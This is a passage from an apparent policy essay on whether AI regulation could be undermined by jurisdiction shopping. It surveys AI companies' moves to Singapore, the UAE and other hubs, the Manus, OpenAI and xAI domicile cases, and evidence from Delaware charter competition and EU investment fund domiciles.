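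These cases weaken the claim that European rules automatically become world rules. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because most of the disputes concerned data protection or competition law, and several of the products reached Europe within a year. Withholding a product from Europe also differs from shopping for a regulator, because the company gives up its European sales.

### What small jurisdictions offer

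Singapore has had the most visible success in attracting AI companies. More than 40 opened or announced an office there in 2026, including Anthropic, Mistral AI and Databricks, according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026). Almost half were American, and most of those chose Singapore for their first office in Asia. Officials courted startup founders around October's Formula One race, and the government assigns staff to help newcomers settle in. Companies from the United States and China can compete there, while some leading American AI tools are unavailable in Hong Kong.

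These figures count offices, and having an Asian sales office in Singapore does not make Singapore the regulator of a model the company sells in Europe. Singapore's best-known AI governance measures, the Model AI Governance Framework and the AI Verify testing toolkit, are voluntary. That may appeal to companies, but customers, official help and political neutrality are more prominent in the reporting.

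Some companies register in Singapore for its name. Tatlow and Feng, in *Explained*, describe "Singapore washing", in which mainland Chinese companies register there to obscure where their owners and money come from. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that after the United States announced its chip rule in November 2026, the Singapore government said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws. This is a small example of the reputational pressure that Romano described for Delaware, but here the pressure came from a large country that could cut off chips. A press statement is also weaker evidence than a change in enforcement.

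The United Arab Emirates competes for AI firms mainly with financial incentives and electricity. Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* lists corporate tax of 0 to 9%, quick company formation in free zones and no tax on personal income or capital gains. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. But the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial law, added rules in 2023. It amended its data protection regulations to put specific duties on companies that process personal data with autonomous systems.

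Malta has tried to sell certification. Its Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act of 2018 created a voluntary scheme, first aimed at blockchain, which the Malta Digital Innovation Authority runs and later extended to AI. An approved auditor checks the system against the authority's requirements. A certificate may reassure a buyer, but it does not replace the procedures in the EU AI Act, so its value abroad depends on whether foreign customers trust it.

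Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, offers an AI regulatory sandbox called Sandkëscht, a time-limited supervised trial in which companies can test a project and get advice on data protection law. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide AI sandboxes. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) observes that member states that set them up early partly hope to attract AI businesses. She warns that national authorities could interpret the Act differently, which would invite "sandbox arbitrage".

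The same article gives reasons why this competition may stay mild. An AI Act sandbox cannot relax the law, and a company that completes one gets no legal presumption that its product conforms. Companies may also worry about confidentiality. Some states could still attract business by offering faster or friendlier advice. Ahern cites studies linking financial-technology sandboxes to more venture investment, but she also finds little research on whether such sandboxes work.

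In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern data in some Saudi data centres. A "private hub" would serve a foreign government, and an "extended hub" would be the responsibility of an approved operator. Both would need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government. In a "virtual hub", a Saudi-based provider would host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi cabinet had approved.

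The draft would let Saudi Arabia sell land and electricity without asking customers to accept Saudi law. A German hospital could store records in Riyadh under German rules, which is nearly the opposite of offering a lenient regulator. But German officials would be far from the machines and would need Saudi cooperation to inspect them. If Saudi Arabia approved a state with weak rules, the same mechanism could import those rules.

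Most of what these places offer would be just as attractive if every country had identical AI law. Tax breaks, research grants, electricity and helpful officials change a company's costs without changing how well it must test a model. These incentives can still harm other governments, for instance by reducing their tax revenue, but that is a different problem from weaker safety rules. El Salvador's offer to technology companies, as Human Progress describes it, is mainly zero tax on income, capital gains and imports. Human Progress also lists Estonia as a haven, although Estonia is an EU member and the AI Act applies there in full.

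### Manus, OpenAI and xAI

Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese company called Butterfly Effect, is the clearest case of a company that changed its domicile and found that its original country could still regulate it. In May 2025 the American investor Benchmark led a $75m funding round. Manus then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where its parent re-registered, which let it bypass US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). At the end of the year it reported $100m in annual recurring revenue, growing by 20% a month (*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*). In December Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2bn.

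China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, opened a security review in January 2026. In March, media reported that Beijing had restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Peninsula's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). On 27 April the commission prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw, in a one-line statement (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

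The commission published little of its reasoning, so outsiders have to infer it. Zhou thinks officials disregarded the Singapore registration because the technology, engineers and data still had close links to China, and suspects they saw the move as an attempt to evade Chinese rules. Zhou says the order is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign AI takeover under security rules in force since 2021.

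The deal was hard to unwind because Meta had reportedly already absorbed Manus staff and technology and investors had received their money, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Manus announced its return to independence in August. In October its parent completed a funding round of more than $500m, and a June report had put its annualised revenue at about the same figure. The same report said the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The figure in that headline is in Singapore dollars.

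China then tightened its general rules with regulations, in force since 1 July 2026, that extend government oversight to every stage of an overseas investment. Advisers interviewed for *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) expected some deals in sensitive fields to slow but did not expect Chinese companies to stop using Singapore as a base. One entrepreneur who works with Chinese AI founders said the founders already knew that China's laws on exporting talent and data would still apply to them abroad.

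Changing domicile can therefore free a company from one state's restriction but not another's. The Manus case is much weaker evidence about safety rules, because both governments were concerned with technology, capital and national rivalry. China could also prevent the founders from leaving. A Californian developer that moved to Singapore would probably face export controls and lose American contracts, but would not face a travel ban.

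OpenAI's restructuring of its for-profit business involved a possible threat to leave California. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over its charitable assets. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave.

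On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI's revised plan to go ahead. The nonprofit kept control of the new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The terms agreed with Delaware require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. California's attorney general also announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in the state.

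Delaware had influence over OpenAI, even on safety, because OpenAI was incorporated there as a charity. A state would not have the same influence over an ordinary startup. OpenAI's reported talk of leaving California may have softened that state's position, or it may have made no difference, since moving offices would probably not have freed assets that OpenAI already held for charitable purposes. OpenAI's commitment to stay does suggest that California valued its presence enough to bargain for it.

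xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, incorporated in Nevada in March 2023. It registered as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported in August 2025. Nevada gives directors strong protection from shareholder lawsuits, which makes xAI a genuine example of choosing company law. The choice did not free it from other states' AI rules. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a Californian law that requires developers to publish information about their training data, a suit it would hardly have needed if a Nevada charter had put it out of California's reach. Its main data centre is in Memphis, where it has had to seek local air-pollution permits for its gas turbines.

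### Are permissive havens a danger or a service?

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) warned that some people would try to hide who controls a model, though nobody in those three cases did. He compared AI with money laundering, in which a chain of companies in different places makes it hard for any one government to see or stop what is happening. In his example, a Bermuda holding company licenses a model from Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. It then sells election misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country. He also pointed out that ships, though large and easy to track, still sail under the flags of countries such as Panama and Liberia to avoid costly rules.

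The laws described above address part of this warning. A state can prosecute the party that bought the misinformation, and the EU AI Act may cover the foreign company if people use its system's output in Europe. But a law is hard to enforce against a shell company with no staff, sales office or assets in the host state. In 2023 Nussbaum thought the large companies then running the best models had too much to lose by acting irresponsibly, but he expected smaller and cheaper models to spread to less cautious operators. Released weights make that easier, because the operator doesn't need the original developer's permission or continued service.

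United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* claims more broadly that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to countries with fewer rules, but it names none that have done so. For companies that depend on large markets, the evidence so far fits Nussbaum's narrower warning about small and secretive operators better than a general flight from regulation.

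The case for havens rests on the mistakes strict governments might make. Human Progress argues that licensing protects established companies, and that competition between governments gives developers somewhere to go when a regulator is slow or captured by incumbents. It compares this to a McDonald's serving customers better because there is a Burger King across the street. It also warns that the United States could lose AI companies as it lost ships, with the US-registered share of world shipping capacity falling from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%.

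This argument has some merit. If every large country adopted the same mistaken rule, comparison with a place that lacked it would reveal the rule's drawbacks, and a country with little AI industry may reasonably prefer a lighter regime. However, the shipping figures show that owners changed flags, not that crews or coastlines became safer. The restaurant comparison also assumes that whoever makes the choice bears the consequences. The argument is therefore strongest for trials whose possible harm stays inside the haven and weakest for a model that anyone can download.

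## What has competition for US corporate charters shown?

American states have competed for company registrations for over a century, and researchers have studied this market more closely than any other kind of jurisdiction shopping. A company with its offices and staff in California can incorporate in Delaware, and courts elsewhere will then apply Delaware law to disputes between its managers and shareholders. This internal affairs rule, which covers only a company's internal relations, works like a recognition system in which the host state almost never refuses to accept another state's rules. California does not require Delaware to protect shareholders equally well.

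A listed company can also move its incorporation to another state later. It typically does this by merging into a subsidiary it has set up in the new state (Kahan 2023, *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*). The board must recommend the merger and holders of at least a majority of the shares must approve it, but little else about the company has to change.

New Jersey was the first state to lead the market for corporate charters. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's permissive statute in 1899, so when New Jersey passed strict antitrust laws in 1913, companies could get similar terms in Delaware. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002), in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*, likewise trace Delaware's lead to rules that put New Jersey's own companies at a disadvantage. Some companies stayed, including ExxonMobil, which kept its 1882 New Jersey charter until July 2026, according to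 Walter (2026), in *ExxonMobil Left New Jersey for Texas*.

Delaware charges companies an annual franchise tax. In return, they get a frequently updated statute and the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury. The tax raised about $600m in 2001, or $3,000 per household of four, although no company paid more than $150,000. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, this tax and similar fees made up 26.6% of the state's net revenue, according to Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026).

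Kahan divides the debate about the market for corporate charters into three questions: whether companies choose law that serves shareholders, whether states compete, and whether a single federal law would be better. The answers are largely independent. For example, companies can choose law that serves shareholders even if no state wrote its law to attract them.

### Do companies choose law that serves shareholders?

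The earliest tests were event studies, which compare a company's share price on the day it announces a move with the price that the wider market's movement would predict. The difference, called the abnormal return, estimates what investors think the news is worth.

In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (2002), Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell reviewed eight such studies, mostly of moves to Delaware, and judged six methodologically sound. Romano's 1985 study of 150 moves found a gain of 4.18%. Three others found gains close to 1%, and the largest study, of 294 moves, found a statistically insignificant loss of 0.15%. The average, weighted by sample size, was a gain of 1.16%.

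Even that modest gain may not come from the law. Companies often move just before doing something else, and 63 of Romano's 150 moves accompanied a programme of acquisitions. Managers can also schedule the shareholder vote for when business is going well. If they move to strengthen their defences against a takeover, investors may infer that a bidder is near and push the price up, even though the new law makes a bid harder. The study that found no gain excluded companies with other major news, such as a dividend increase, at the time of the move.

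Robert Daines (2001) compared companies by Tobin's Q instead of studying announcements. Tobin's Q is the ratio of a company's market value to the book value of its assets. Between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies scored about 5% higher than similar companies elsewhere. But the gap fell from 12% in 1986 to 5% in 1987, and rose from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992, while Delaware law changed far less. Guhan Subramanian repeated the work with improved methods and found a smaller premium of 2–3% from 1991 to 1996, and no detectable premium afterwards.

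Bebchuk and colleagues raise a more basic problem with Daines's comparison. If registering in Delaware added 5% to a company's value, about half of all listed companies were passing up that gain. Those companies must differ from the rest in some way, perhaps in the quality of their managers or lawyers, and that difference could explain the gap in value. Daines's control variables explained only 13% of the variation in whether companies chose Delaware.

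In *The Delaware Delusion* (2015), Anderson and Manns used mergers to test whether investors value Delaware law. When a Delaware company absorbs one from Ohio, the Ohio company's assets come under Delaware law. They studied 635 mergers between listed companies from 2001 to 2011 and measured how the combined value of buyer and target changed over the three days around each announcement, adjusting for the market's movement, the companies' sizes and whether the buyer paid in cash or shares. If investors valued Delaware law, mergers that brought assets under it should have done better than mergers that took assets out. They did 0.2 percentage points worse, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.47 to +1.11).

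Anderson and Manns conclude that Delaware law neither adds nor subtracts significant value, and that lawyers recommend it out of habit. Their test makes a large Delaware effect unlikely, but it cannot exclude the 1% that the event studies found. Only the target's assets change law, so if the target makes up a quarter of the combined company, a law worth 1% of asset value would raise the total by 0.25% when the target moves to Delaware law and lower it by 0.25% when the target leaves it. That difference of half a percentage point would fall well inside the test's confidence interval.

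### Why a Delaware premium would not prove a race to the top

Suppose a company, Pellworth, would be worth €1bn if states did not compete for charters. Competition leads every state to shield managers from takeovers, which cuts Pellworth's value by €50m wherever it registers. Delaware's court adds back €10m, so the company is worth €960m there and €950m elsewhere. A researcher comparing states would find a Delaware premium of about 1%, even though competition had left shareholders €40m worse off. Bebchuk and colleagues make the general argument that a comparison between states cannot show whether all of them have moved in the wrong direction.

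Kahan adds that a large premium would be odd if states competed vigorously. Rivals competing to serve shareholders would copy Delaware and close the gap, while competition to serve managers would give Delaware little reason to be much better for shareholders than other states. A lasting premium would suggest that the other states were not competing very hard.

Cheffins, Bank and Wells used three indexes to score shareholder rights since 1899 in Delaware, in Illinois and in a model statute that many states adopt. Two indexes fell modestly and the third was mixed, with similar trends in all three bodies of law. Illinois and the drafters of the model statute hardly competed for charters during much of this period, so Kahan thinks competition may not have caused the decline.

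Takeover law offers the best evidence for the pessimists. Bebchuk and Cohen found that states with more laws against hostile takeovers kept more of their local companies. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed extreme versions that lowered the share prices of companies registered there, but the three states did no worse in the charter market. A later study by Eldar and Magnolfi, however, found that companies tended to avoid states with strong anti-takeover laws. Kahan doubts that these statutes matter much, because a board can already stop a bidder with a "poison pill", which threatens to dilute the bidder's stake. His own study of companies going public found that the quality of a state's courts and the flexibility of its law affected where companies incorporated, but its takeover statutes did not.

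### The value of using the same law as everyone else

Some of Delaware's appeal comes from its popularity. When thousands of companies use the same law, courts settle more of its open questions, more lawyers learn it and investors know what to expect. These benefits, which economists call network effects, make it hard to infer a law's quality from the number of companies that use it.

Sarath Sanga tried to separate the effect of better law from network effects. Several legal changes in 1985 and 1986 made Delaware more attractive, and its share of charters jumped, then kept rising. Sanga treated the jump as a response to better law and the later rise as a network effect, and concluded that network effects explained most of the increase. Kahan, who describes the study, argues that this method could understate or overstate network effects. Companies that expected Delaware to become more popular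 may have incorporated there immediately, so some of the jump could also be a network effect. Later events, including a 1989 ruling that strengthened boards against hostile bids, could explain some of the later rise.

Studies of private companies also suggest that familiarity leads companies to choose Delaware. One found that law firms with national practices tend to recommend Delaware, while local firms recommend the home state. Another found that start-ups with more out-of-state investors were more likely to choose Delaware, but found no sign that the quality of a state's courts or the flexibility of its law affected the choice. These founders may still be choosing sensibly, because a charter that investors already understand saves time and legal fees. But their choices put little pressure on Delaware to improve its rules.

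### How hard do states compete?

Bebchuk and Hamdani found that in 2002 Delaware had about 85% of the listed companies that had incorporated outside their headquarters state. It had 216 such companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, and every other state had fewer than ten. Most companies not incorporated in Delaware were incorporated in their headquarters state.

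Bebchuk and Hamdani think small states would have liked Delaware's income but saw no way to win it. A challenger would need years to build a court and a body of precedent, and Delaware could copy any improvement in the meantime. Even a law much better for shareholders would attract few companies quickly unless managers liked it too, because only the board can propose moving to another state.

Kahan and Ehud Kamar agree that other states hardly competed, but give more weight to politics in explaining why. Most states charged a low flat tax, or taxed business done in the state regardless of where the company was registered, so extra charters would have brought in little money. Creating a specialist court could require a constitutional amendment and anger lawyers who wanted to keep jury trials. In their view, serious competition could start whenever a state's politics changed.

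Romano objects that this understates the competition, because states often revise their company law to avoid losing local companies to Delaware. She calls this defensive competition and argues that Delaware has to keep up in case one of those states becomes a real rival. She also found that states more dependent on franchise taxes adopted legal innovations faster. Kahan replies that most states earn too little from charters for revenue to explain what they do.

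Nevada is the clearest exception from before the 2020s. In 2003 it raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100, which gave it a reason to attract more companies. Michal Barzuza found that the state attracts companies seeking extremely lax law. Nevada has had about 6–7% of the companies that incorporate outside their home state, so a state can profit from lax law without displacing the market leader.

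### Would a federal company law do better?

A federal law would apply to every company, so managers could not escape it by moving to another state, but they could still lobby Congress. Delaware has a reason to resist lobbying that would make its charters less attractive. Congress would have less reason to resist because it has no charters to lose. Kahan therefore thinks it is unclear whether federal law would favour managers more or less than Delaware law does. It would probably be better than the laws of states that do not compete, partly because companies across the country would share its precedents. But if Congress made a serious mistake, companies would have no alternative.

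Roe saw the threat of federal intervention as the main pressure on Delaware, but Kahan and Edward Rock argue that this threat is serious mainly when a scandal makes intervention popular. At other times, federal inertia protects Delaware as long as managers and investors are both reasonably content.

Some critics of the present system want to give shareholders more choice rather than take it away. Bebchuk and Hamdani propose offering an optional federal charter and letting shareholders start a move to another state themselves. Anderson and Manns also want shareholders to vote on the state of incorporation, which would force lawyers to justify recommending Delaware.

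### The Tesla ruling and Delaware's response

In January 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56bn Tesla pay package. Musk held only 21.9% of the shares, but the court found that he in effect controlled the negotiations, through his roles at Tesla and his ties to the directors who were meant to bargain with him. Musk told his followers, "Never incorporate your company in the state of Delaware." Tesla moved to Texas that June. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the ruling, according to Walter.

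In March 2025, well before that reversal, Delaware's legislature passed SB 21, which Legal 500's *“DExit” in Review* describes in detail. Previously, courts closely reviewed a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder unless both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Under SB 21, approval by either group is enough for most deals, though a controller who wants to buy out everyone else still needs both. Shareholders with less than a third of the votes no longer count as controlling, so Musk, with 21.9%, would not have qualified.

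An investor in the energy company Clearway challenged SB 21, arguing that it unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The ruling protects directors and controlling shareholders from damages and court orders if they follow the approval procedure, according to Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*. Bell, Kristy and colleagues report in *Open for Business* that the court also upheld the law's retroactive provision, so the law covers some older disputes.

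SB 21 is unusually good evidence that competition can change a law. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented Delaware in the case, says the legislature acted amid concerns that companies might leave, and that supporters stressed the need to safeguard franchise revenue. It is harder to establish whether the change harms shareholders. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) calls the judgment a win for founders, insiders and private equity owners. Minority shareholders lost one of two checks on deals with a controller, but they could still benefit overall if that protection is worth less to them than the savings on lawsuits and the deals that the old rules would have deterred.

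Texas and Nevada went further in some respects, as Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, in *Is “DExit” real?*, explain.

| State | Main change in 2025 | Court for company disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | One approval instead of two protects most deals with a controlling shareholder | Court of Chancery |
| Texas | A company may require shareholders to own up to 3% before suing directors on its behalf | Business Court, open since September 2024 |
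| Nevada | Directors are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law | Business divisions of ordinary courts; a dedicated court is proposed |

Tesla was worth $582bn when it moved to Texas. At that value, meeting the state's 3% threshold would take a stake of more than $17bn, so few investors could bring a suit alone.

In February 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court declined to make it harder for companies to leave the state. The case concerned Tripadvisor's plan to move to Nevada, where directors would face less risk of being sued. A lower court had said that judges should examine closely whether the move was fair to shareholders. The Supreme Court held that the reduced risk to directors was too speculative a benefit to justify such scrutiny, since no lawsuit was pending or threatened.

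### Why companies left while Delaware grew

According to Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends*, 33 listed companies worth at least $250m left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five moved in. Twelve of the departures came in the first half of 2026, seven to Texas and five to Nevada, so SB 21 had not stopped them. The departures were few relative to the 3,579 US-headquartered listed companies of that size, but some of the companies that left were very large.

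Meanwhile, more new companies were choosing Delaware. Verstein, in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, counted an average of 1,090 new Delaware corporations a week from 2020 to 2024. In data for 2025 through October, the weekly average was 309 higher, while the rest of the country had no significant increase. Over a full year, the extra 309 a week would add up to about 16,000 corporations.

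Verstein does not attribute the growth to SB 21, because the growth began before the bill appeared in February 2025. It also came long after the previous year's amendments. Expectations of further reform and the change of president may have contributed. The figures rule out a general flight from Delaware, but they do not show that founders approve of its new law.

The two trends involve different kinds of company. Legal 500 found that, by March 2026, 49 listed companies had left Delaware or proposed to leave. Of these, 40 had a founder in charge, had a large shareholder or belonged to a group of mostly technology businesses. A founder who controls a listed company gains directly from rules that make it harder for other shareholders to sue. A start-up is more concerned with raising money from investors who know Delaware law.

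The pattern is similar among companies going public. Jetley and Mulford found that Delaware's share of the larger IPOs rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026. Its share by market value was only 7%, almost entirely because SpaceX, valued at $1.77tn, had chosen Texas.

Delaware can afford these departures for now. Private companies pay about two-thirds of its charter revenue, and at the 2002 cap of $150,000 per company, losing 33 companies would cost less than $5m a year. The longer-term risk is that Delaware could become less attractive to start-ups. Large companies generate many of the disputes from which its judges build precedent, and if enough of them leave, the network effects that draw start-ups could weaken. The legislature changed the law for every Delaware corporation to keep a small group of large companies that could credibly threaten to leave.

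Shareholder votes are an imperfect check on these moves. Dell's shareholders approved its move to Texas with 97% support (Revell 2026, *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas*), but Michael Dell held 78% of the votes. Exxon's result is more informative because its largest shareholder had only 9%. About 71% backed its move to Texas, even though the two main firms that advise investors on voting had warned that it would make suing harder. At the aircraft maker Archer Aviation, a proposal to move to Texas won only 31% and failed.

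Share prices have not settled the matter either. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) studied 47 recent announcements, mostly of moves to Texas or Nevada, and found an average abnormal return of −0.22%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample is too small to reliably detect an effect below about 1.1%, so the study could easily miss a gain or loss as large as those in the older studies. Many of the announcement dates also still needed checking. The averages for the 19 moves to Texas (−1.11%) and the 25 to Nevada (−1.66%) are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, because the other three companies would need to have gained about 17% on average.

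Companies that moved to Texas also took a political risk. In November 2026, Texas voters replaced the three appeal judges who hear cases from the new Business Court and elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the court's judges in 2028. Newsday's columnist notes that Texas earns almost nothing from charters, so it lacks the commitment that Romano saw in Delaware. Texas's low charter revenue also supports Kahan and Kamar's view that politics, more than revenue, determines when large states compete.

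### What carries over to the approval of AI

Delaware's experience suggests that a jurisdiction that depends on fees will respond quickly when important customers threaten to leave. The legislature passed SB 21 about a month after its introduction, even though Delaware had more than two million registered businesses and its number of new corporations was rising. An authority that approved advanced AI models might have five developers of similar size as its customers. If one left, the authority would lose a fifth of its fees, so each developer would have far more influence over it than Tesla had over Delaware.

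Network effects could also keep the first popular authority in the lead, regardless of how well it tested models. Once developers, their lawyers and foreign regulators had learned its procedures, a stricter or more competent rival might struggle to attract business.

The restraints on charter competition apply much less well to AI. Archer's shareholders could vote down its move, but Pellworth could have its model approved in a lenient state without asking anyone outside the company. People harmed by misuse of that model would have had no vote on where it was approved and no shares to sell.

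## What has competition to host investment funds shown?

European investment funds are a closer comparison to AI approvals than company charters are, because fund law mainly protects customers, who have no say in where a fund is domiciled. A fund pools many people's savings and invests them in shares or bonds. Many European funds have a passport, and two small states, Luxembourg and Ireland, now host more than half of the industry.

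### The parts of a fund

Suppose a Frankfurt bank wants to offer savers in Germany, France and Italy a fund of American shares. As the promoter, the bank comes up with the idea, lends the fund its name and arranges the sales. A manager in London picks the shares. An administrator in Dublin keeps the accounts and calculates the value of one unit of the fund each day. A custodian in Luxembourg, which EU law calls a depositary, holds the shares and checks that the manager follows the rules. The fund is little more than a legal shell. It is domiciled in Luxembourg, so Luxembourg's regulator authorises it.

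Separating these jobs protects savers, since a manager who never holds the shares cannot easily steal them. It also lets the promoter put each job in a different country. In a 2013 book on European financial centres, the economist Gunnar Lang cites estimates that asset management makes up about 30% of the cost of running an equity fund, accounting 28% and custody 14%. A domicile can therefore earn substantial revenue from accounting and custody while managers elsewhere make the investment decisions. In *Luxembourg and Ireland in Global Financial Networks* (2022), the geographers Dariusz Wójcik, Michael Urban and Sabine Dörry found that the two countries doubled their joint share of European funds to over half between 2003 and 2019, while investment management concentrated in London.

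### Two early movers

The European Community created the passport with a 1985 directive on Undertakings for Collective Investment in Transferable Securities (UCITS), and the funds are now also called UCITS. A UCITS had to hold liquid securities, spread its risks (normally with no more than 5% of its assets in any one issuer) and entrust its assets to a separate depositary. Once the home state had authorised the fund, the promoter could sell it in every other member state.

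Host states still slowed cross-border sales by requiring a promoter to notify each of them, wait up to two months and often supply extra documents. Under a reform in force since July 2011, the home regulator sends the file straight to the host regulator, which has cut the wait to days. The reform also lets a company run a fund in another member state without a subsidiary there.

Luxembourg put the 1985 directive into national law in 1988, before any other state. Ireland's fund industry began in 1989, with low taxes for companies that set up in Dublin's new financial services centre. Luxembourg adopted a 2001 revision of the directive in December 2002. Germany followed in 2004 with stricter conditions. By Lang's account, it adopted features of Luxembourg's law three years later, so a large state was adjusting its rules towards those of a small one.

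According to industry data in Lang's book, Luxembourg and Ireland's combined share of the assets in European mutual funds rose from about 20% in 1998 to 45% by mid-2011. In 1998, France held more than Luxembourg. In mid-2011, fund assets were worth 572% of a year's national income in Luxembourg and 680% in Ireland, against 50% in Germany. American and British companies promoted 81% of the fund assets in Dublin.

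Ireland appears to be catching up in more recent figures. ESMA's *Costs and Performance of EU Retail Investment Products 2025* (2026) compares older and newer share classes, which are versions of a fund with their own fees. Luxembourg had 63% of the classes on sale in every year from 2020 to 2024, and Ireland had 16%. Among the classes that entered the sample in 2024, Luxembourg had 48% and Ireland 22%. These percentages are based on the number of share classes, so they show where promoters set up new products rather than how much money each country's funds hold.

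Neither state needs high approval fees to profit from hosting funds. In the mid-2000s Luxembourg charged €2,650 to authorise a fund, while Germany charged €1,500. But Luxembourg also levies an annual subscription tax, at 0.05% of assets for most funds, so a fund of €1bn pays €500,000 a year. This gives Luxembourg an interest in attracting and keeping large funds, much as Delaware has an interest in keeping companies.

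### What fund companies say they want

In the summer of 2009, Lang sent a questionnaire to the managers who decided on domicile at all 68 fund companies listed by the German industry association. The 47 who answered represented 78% of the German UCITS market. They scored 24 factors from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important) and then rated six countries on them.

| Rank of 24 | Factor | Average score |
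|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fund law, above all its stability | 4.76 |
| 2 | Approval process | 4.51 |
| 3 | Availability of specialised staff | 4.47 |
| 4 | Qualifications of staff | 4.45 |
| 7 | Taxation | 4.00 |
| 11 | Investor protection | 3.89 |
| 15 | Labour costs | 3.64 |
| 20 | Authorisation costs | 3.36 |

Luxembourg came out best on almost every factor that mattered, and nearly 93% of the managers rated its approval process good or very good. Approval times on paper do not fully explain this, because the managers also liked the process in Ireland, where approval took at least six weeks, compared with two in Luxembourg, three in Germany and four in France. They seem to have valued a regulator that knew the business and dealt with them predictably. The clustering of specialist staff is a network effect like the one that helped Delaware.

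Tax ranks below law and expertise, but its score of 4.00 still means "important". Managers may also have scored it modestly because the leading candidates hardly differ on it. Over 70% of managers rated Ireland, Luxembourg and Switzerland favourably on tax. If a country doubled its tax, the factor might matter more than its score suggests. The survey also covers only companies selling in Germany, and it records managers' stated views rather than their actual decisions.

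Investor protection ranked eleventh. Lang thinks this is because the common UCITS rules left little difference between countries. That explanation is reasonable for most of what the directive covered, but it fits custodians poorly, because six months earlier a fraud in New York had exposed a large difference between countries in what custodians owed to savers.

### Do savers pay less?

If competition between domiciles serves savers, it should lower the fees they pay. Lang tested this on 11,735 funds from 22 countries that started between 1997 and 2006. The average total expense ratio (a fund's yearly costs as a percentage of its assets), weighted by assets, was 1.45% in Luxembourg, 1.05% in Ireland, 1.08% in Germany and 1.11% in France.

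These averages mix different products. Equity funds cost more to run than money market funds, and a fund sold in many countries has to pay more distributors. The average Luxembourg fund in the sample was sold in 12 countries, while most French and German funds were sold only at home. Lang therefore used regressions, which estimate the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. Larger funds and larger fund companies charged less, which supports the case for letting promoters concentrate their business in one place. The estimated effect of domicile varied with the national characteristics included in the regression. Luxembourg funds ranged from equally expensive to 47 basis points (0.47 percentage points) more expensive than others, and Irish funds ranged from 5 basis points more expensive to 59 cheaper.

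Luxembourg did seem to make selling funds abroad cheaper. Lang reports that selling a fund in seven countries instead of one adds almost 30 basis points to its expenses, and that a Luxembourg fund sold in seven countries saves 24 basis points on distribution compared with a fund from elsewhere sold in as many. But in the same regression, with the fullest set of controls, Luxembourg funds start out about 39 basis points more expensive and recover just under 4 for each country of sale. They would draw level at about ten countries, or at thirteen with fewer controls, so the typical Luxembourg fund was close to breaking even. This estimate is rough, because few funds from outside the two centres sold in that many countries.

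Lang also found that fees were higher in countries where a fund could start sooner. His explanation is that the first funds to follow a fashion, such as gold, can charge more because early buyers care less about cost. If so, fast approval is worth a lot to promoters, and savers get new products sooner but not necessarily cheaply.

Khorana, Servaes and Tufano (2009), in *Mutual Fund Fees Around the World*, studied a larger sample of 46,580 fund classes sold in 18 countries in 2002. They too found that large funds charge less, but that funds from certain offshore domiciles charge more, especially when they sell into countries with higher taxes. In a 2006 draft, they compared management fees and total expenses separately. Luxembourg funds had management fees about 7 basis points lower than domestic funds, and Dublin funds' management fees did not differ from those of domestic funds. Total expenses,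 which include administration and some distribution costs, were higher for both.

Khorana and colleagues suggested that some investors paid extra to hide their savings from their home tax authorities. That motive has since weakened because EU states now automatically exchange information on foreigners' accounts.

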